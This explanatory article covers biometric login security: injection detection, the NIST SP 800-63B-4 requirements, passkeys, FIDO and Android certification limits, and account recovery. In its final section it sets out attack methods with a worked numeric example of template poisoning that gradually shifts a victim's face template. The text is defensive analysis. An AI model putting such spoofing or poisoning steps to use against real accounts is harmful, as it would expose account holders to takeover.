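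The international standard that will succeed the CEN specification, ISO/IEC 25456, is unfinished. Work began in January 2025, the first draft followed in April, and the comment period ended in June. A year later, ISO still listed the standard as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. In February 2026, Allgrove expected the standard to take almost another two years.

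### Whether checking the source will outlast checking the image

Some in the industry believe that banks should rely less on the image and more on proof of where the data came from. In an analysis quoted by Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of the vendor Verifyo argues for replacing the video, where possible, with identity data signed by a trusted issuer. A more realistic deepfake would not help an attacker forge that signature. The image can only become less reliable as evidence as artificial faces improve, and a replayed video already shows the real person's face.

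The software that checks the source often runs on a device that belongs to the attacker. Security measures on a phone normally protect an owner who wants them to work, but an impostor who logs in as Anna from their own phone wants them to fail, and can spend weeks taking the phone apart in private. Stiglic says that Innovatrics weighs the signals from the device, the image and the session on its server, where attackers can't reach them. This protects the decision, but some of the signals still come from the attacker's phone.

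This objection is strongest against checks that only observe behaviour. The virtual camera detector and the motion check are classifiers that attackers try to fool, just as PAD is, and they will probably need retraining whenever attackers learn to imitate what they measure. Allgrove says that an injection test provides less assurance as time passes, so laboratories have to repeat it regularly. There is little reason to expect these checks to stay effective longer than the ones that examine the image.

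A secret key in protected hardware should last longer, because the attacker has to extract it or find a flaw in the device. But many attackers could exploit a single flaw in a popular phone until the manufacturer fixes it or banks stop accepting that model. Even if nobody can extract the key, the camera will still sign a video of a mask, so an attacker who can no longer inject anything will return to presentation attacks. Mendez's signed identity data have a similar gap, since they prove that somebody holds Anna's credential, but the bank still has to check whether that person is Anna.

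Checks on the source are most durable when the bank already knows the device's key. The bank can require existing customers to use their registered phone, and an attacker's phone will not have the right key, however well it imitates a camera. Someone opening an account has not registered a phone yet, so the bank has to judge an unfamiliar device.

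## What secure biometric authentication requires

If a bank already knows the key in Anna's phone, it doesn't have to decide from a video alone whether she is logging in. The American federal guidelines NIST SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok et al., July 2025) allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, something the user has, such as a phone or a security key. The guidelines cover logins to federal services over a network, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily.

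The restriction exists partly because the false match rate (FMR) does not account for active impersonation, and because a biometric comparison yields only a probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Biometrics are also not secret, and few systems have the template protection that would let a service revoke them. Storing them centrally raises privacy concerns as well.

### The federal rules

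In these guidelines "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor | A physical authenticator | – |
| False matches | FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | – |
| False rejections | – | FNMR below 5% |
| Copies | PAD for faces | PAD for fingerprints and irises; IAPAR below 0.07 |
| Voices | No voice comparison | – |
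| Failures in a row | Delays after 5, or 10 with PAD; no more biometric attempts after 50, or 100 with PAD | – |
| Place of comparison | If on a server, an authenticated sensor or device and a protected connection | On the user's device |
| Alternative | A non-biometric option for every user | – |

The FMR limit makes a stranger's face about as likely to succeed as a random guess at a four-digit PIN. It is stricter than the limit in the 2017 edition. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* says the limit was changed to align with other standards that had advanced since then.

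The FMR limit has to hold for each demographic group because the overall rate can be low even when members of one group often match one another. Suppose a comparator has an FMR of 1 in 20,000 overall but 1 in 4,000 among people of one sex and skin tone. Temoshok and colleagues consider it infeasible to use a different threshold for each group, so the vendor has to improve the comparator or raise the threshold for everybody, which would increase false rejections in every group.

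The limit on the false non-match rate (FNMR) is only a recommendation. Temoshok and colleagues note that a rejected user can often try again or log in another way.

The guidelines give no reason for making presentation attack detection (PAD) compulsory for faces but only recommended for fingerprints and irises. The likely reason is that pictures of faces are so easy to find. The guidelines also give no reason for banning voice comparison, but voice cloning would be a sufficient one.

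The 7% limit on accepted copies is also a recommendation. A face login that accepted 20% of copies could still meet every basic requirement if it had some form of PAD. It might lose the more generous retry limit, since ten failures are allowed only if the PAD meets the requirements.

These retry limits restrict an attacker less than they seem to. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. An attacker could still make the remaining 45 attempts in under 23 minutes, so the overall limit matters more than the delays. That limit is low enough to stop most strangers from guessing, but a system with presentation attack detection allows ten attempts before the first delay, which may be enough for a good copy to succeed.

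The requirement for PINs is stricter. The device must stop accepting a PIN after at most ten wrong entries, so a thief has at most a 0.1% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

### A passkey login

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one account at one website. The device keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, develops passkey standards. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, estimated that more than 4 billion passkeys were in use, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO’s Andrew Shikiar predicts the triumph of wallets in 2026* (2026).

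If Anna's bank uses passkeys, she logs in like this:

1. The bank's server sends a new random number to her phone.
2. The phone looks for a private key that belongs to the bank's domain name.
3. Anna taps a button to confirm that she wants to log in. The phone takes a picture of her face, checks that it is live and compares it with the template stored on the phone.
4. If the face passes, the phone signs the random number with the private key.
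5. The server checks the signature with the public key and lets Anna in.

Biometric Update's *SecuGen Unity 20 fingerprint key gains FIDO2 certification* (2026) describes a security key that checks the fingerprint on the device and then answers the website's challenge, so no biometric data reaches the computer or the website.

Signing a new random number at each login prevents replays, as it does for a camera that signs its pictures. A fake website that tries to pass Anna's login on to her bank gets no signature from her phone, because the phone has no key for the fake site's address.

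Step 3 includes a tap because a phone's front camera may capture Anna's face while she is reading the news. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require an explicit action if taking the picture doesn't show that she meant to log in. They also require the face check for the bank's key to be separate from the one that unlocks the phone. Someone who snatches her unlocked phone can read her messages but still has to pass another check to use the key.

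Passkeys make stolen pictures of faces much less useful to an attacker. If a bank compares faces on its server with no other check, and the system accepts 7% of copies, an attacker with good pictures of 10,000 customers can open about 700 accounts by trying once per customer. If the bank instead uses passkeys that cannot leave the customers' phones, an attacker who has stolen ten phones can open at most ten accounts, even with perfect copies. But a thief who has both a customer's phone and a copy of her face may be no less likely to succeed than before.

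### Comparing faces on a server

The federal rules would forbid the face-only login in this example, but they allow a server to compare faces if the customer also uses a physical authenticator. Temoshok and colleagues prefer comparison on the device because attackers can do more damage at a central server. A single breach there could expose every customer's template.

If the server accepts attempts from unknown devices, anyone can also lock Anna out by repeatedly failing to authenticate as her. Authenticating the sensor or device before capturing a sample makes this harder.

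Running the detector on a server has advantages too, because the operator can see which copies people are trying and improve the detector quickly. If the detector runs on the phone, an attacker who owns the same model as Anna can study it in private, and nobody at the bank learns about the failed attempts.

A more basic objection to comparison on the device is that it ties the two factors together. Someone who takes full control of Anna's phone may be able to skip the face check and use the key directly, so the bank in effect has only one factor.

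Phone makers try to prevent this by isolating the biometric check from the rest of the phone. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* rates a design as secure only if an attacker who controls the operating system still can't read raw biometric data or inject false data. This defence fails if the isolated part has a flaw, but an attacker would still have to gain access to each phone. A flaw in the bank's server, by contrast, could affect all customers at once.

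### What the certification levels guarantee

A bank that relies on its customers' phones for authentication can't test them all, so it depends on ratings set by others. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines four levels for the biometric component of a device. Android sorts biometric sensors into three classes, which determine what a phone's sensor may be used for. The table gives the highest error rates each level allows.

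| Level | False matches | False rejections | Copies accepted | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO BioLevel 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% | Accuracy test with 25 people |
| FIDO BioLevel 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% | Accuracy test with 245 people |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% | Accuracy test with 25 people |
| FIDO BioLevel 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% | Accuracy test with 245 people |
| Android Class 1 | 0.002% | 10%, recommended | 30% | Not available to other companies' apps |
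| Android Class 2 | 0.002% | 10%, recommended | 20% | Apps can use it, but not to unlock keys |
| Android Class 3 | 0.002% | 10%, recommended | 7% | Apps can also use it to unlock keys |

A test with 25 people is too small to confirm an FMR of 1 in 10,000. At BioLevels 1 and 2 the laboratory therefore confirms only 1%, and the vendor has to support the stricter figure with its own data. (Another passage in the FIDO document assigns the false match limits differently, but 1% was the benchmark for a Level 2 fingerprint product that Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* describes.)

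FIDO and Android apply their limits on accepted copies differently. FIDO laboratories test 14 kinds of copy, and each kind has to stay within the limit, so a low average can't make up for one kind that usually works. Android limits the overall rate for Class 3 to 7% but allows up to 20% for the more elaborate kinds of attack. It strongly recommends, but does not require, keeping the rate for each kind below 7%.

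Each enrolled finger gives an impostor another chance to match, so FIDO also limits the combined false match rate of all enrolled fingers to 1 in 10,000. A reader that lets people enrol ten fingers therefore needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000 for each.

Android limits how long a biometric can replace the PIN. A phone with a Class 3 sensor has to ask for the PIN, pattern or password at least every 72 hours, and a phone with a weaker sensor at least every 24 hours. A thief with a working copy of Anna's face can therefore use it for three days at most, unless they also learn her PIN.

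A device can carry the FIDO logo even if no one has tested it against copies of biometric traits. Biometric Update reports that FIDO requires a certified biometric component only from the third level of its separate security certification. The SecuGen key is certified at the first level, where biometric certification is optional.

FIDO also certifies face verification for identity proofing. Products must accept no more than 7% of any one kind of copy and less than 4% of all copies together. In 2026, Biometric Update reported that version 5.0 of these requirements would add test subjects at Level 2 and set stricter limits on false acceptances and false rejections, to match the federal guidelines more closely. The report gave no new figures, and FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 as the active version.

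### Whether 7% is too high

The federal guidelines, BioLevels 2 and 2+, and Android's Class 3 all set 7% as the limit on how often a system may accept a copied biometric. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that the rate should be closer to 1% for the protection to be called strong.

In 2020, NIST's guidelines recommended that biometric systems stop at least 90% of presentation attacks. A public comment to NIST that year argued that a 10% success rate for attacks was far too high for a credible security method, and that 0.1% would be reasonable, measured over at least 1,000 tests and combined with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5%.

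The limits are maximums, so a buyer who knows only that a product is certified can't tell whether it accepts 1% of copies or 6%. Good products may stay well below the limits. FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim for much lower rates than required, because results vary between tests and a product close to the limit could fail by chance. The fingerprint product from Elan, a Taiwanese manufacturer, accepted less than 1% of copies in 2,100 attempts.

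Very low rates are also hard to verify. Elan's 2,100 attempts would be consistent with testing 14 kinds of copy on 15 people, ten times each, which gives 150 tries per kind. If a product rejects all 150, testers can be 95% confident only that it accepts that kind less than about 2% of the time, even if the tries are independent. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries per kind with no successes, so the 1,000 tests in the public comment would not be enough. Confirming 1% would take about 300, twice as many as in this example, so the amount of testing needed is a good argument against a limit of 0.1% but a poor one against 1%.

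The better argument for the 7% standard is that an attacker also needs the victim's device, which distant criminals rarely have. Google has made a related distinction since 2018, when it stopped letting weak biometrics authorise payments that depend on a key in the phone, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*.

This defence doesn't help people whose partner or flatmate can pick up their phone at night. A biometric that gives each spoofing attempt a 7% chance of success protects them poorly, and a PIN that nobody has seen them type is safer. I think 7% is acceptable for a biometric that only unlocks a key on the device, but that limit would be easier to defend if the federal guidelines required it.

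### Users whom the system rejects

Stricter limits can also shut out genuine users, and the average FNMR may not show it. Suppose a fingerprint reader wrongly rejects 1% of attempts by 95% of its users, and 80% of attempts by the other 5%, whose fingertips are badly worn. Its average FNMR is 4.95%, which satisfies the federal recommendation even though one user in 20 can hardly log in.

FIDO's optional test for differences between groups requires a false rejection rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. FIDO chose 6% because groups of little more than 50 people might otherwise fail by chance. This test would find a camera that works badly for dark skin, but it could easily miss a high rejection rate among people with worn fingertips if they were spread across all the groups. The researcher Neily Sanon points out in Biometric Update's *Biometric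 testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow* that there is also no general agreement on how to measure fairness in face recognition.

The federal rules deal with this by guaranteeing everyone a non-biometric option. People with worn fingertips can unlock their key with a PIN, so a bank doesn't have to accept more impostors to keep them as customers. They still need a device, and someone without a smartphone may have to buy a security key.

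### Fallback and account recovery

An attacker can use the alternative too. In terms of the Breach formula, which gives the success rate of the best possible attack, an account with several ways in is no safer than the weakest of them:

- Breach(account) ≥ the largest of Breach(biometric), Breach(PIN) and Breach(recovery)

An attacker might get past the face check and the device key 0.1% of the time but persuade the bank's telephone staff to reset the account 5% of the time. The account's breach rate is then at least 5%, however few copies of the owner's face the face check accepts.

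On a phone, the fallback is usually the PIN. Android lets the PIN re-enable a biometric sensor that has shut down after too many failed attempts, and phones must require it before anyone can add a new face or fingerprint. This stops a stranger who finds the phone unlocked from enrolling their own. But a colleague who has watched the owner type the PIN can enrol his own face. He then passes the liveness check without a fake because he is presenting his own live face.

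If Anna loses her phone, she loses the key in it and needs to recover her account. Some passkeys avoid this problem by synchronising across a user's devices, so she can log in with her tablet. But someone who takes over the account that synchronises them may obtain the keys without touching her phone.

Temoshok and colleagues' highest level of assurance therefore requires a key that cannot leave its device. Canada's revised national standard also requires such keys, and requires templates to stay on the device, according to Biometric Update's *Canada adds PAD, PKC sections to national biometric authentication standard* (2026). These keys are harder to steal but also harder to replace. Anna can prepare for losing her device by registering a second one in advance. If she hasn't, the bank has to establish her identity again, and an attacker can pretend to be her and claim to have lost the device.

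Stricter retry limits send more people through account recovery. Temoshok and colleagues chose a general limit of 100 failed attempts per account to balance stopping guesses against sparing users recovery. Shikiar warned in Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* that weak checks when people open an account create "a big back door for attackers". Recovery has the same weakness if a bank reuses those checks to replace a lost key.

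### Templates that update themselves

An attacker may also be able to replace Anna's template without knowing her PIN. Faces change with age, so some systems adjust the template a little after each successful login. This keeps the FNMR low without asking people to enrol again, but each wrongly accepted sample can make the next one easier to accept. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) examined how attackers could exploit this by feeding the system samples that gradually change the template, which is called template poisoning.

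In a simplified, invented example, the template is a point on a line. Anna's face is at 0 and the attacker's is at 10. The comparator accepts any sample within 3 of the template, then moves the template a third of the way toward that sample. The attacker's own face is too far from the template at first, so the attacker submits an artificial face at 3, which moves the template to 1. The next artificial face, at 4, moves it to 2. After seven accepted samples the template is at 7, close enough for the comparator to accept the attacker's real face.

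The attacker needs artificial faces that get past the PAD, or a way to inject them behind the camera, only for these seven samples. After that, even a perfect liveness check won't stop the attacker. Anna may interrupt the attack by logging in, since each login pulls the template back toward 0 as long as the system still recognises her. Once the template has moved beyond 3, the phone rejects her and she may notice that something is wrong. If the system adds new templates and keeps the old ones, both Anna and the attacker can get in, and she may notice nothing.

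Temoshok and colleagues allow systems to update the template as the user changes. They require systems to erase the samples immediately afterwards and to limit the time allowed for adaptation, but they don't specify how long. Erasing the samples protects privacy but does nothing to prevent poisoning, and a time limit may not stop an attacker who needs only seven logins. A more direct defence would be to keep the original template and reject any update that moves too far from it. In the example, a maximum distance of 2 would prevent the system from ever accepting the attacker's face. However, Anna would have to enrol again, with her PIN, once her face had changed too much for the system to follow.
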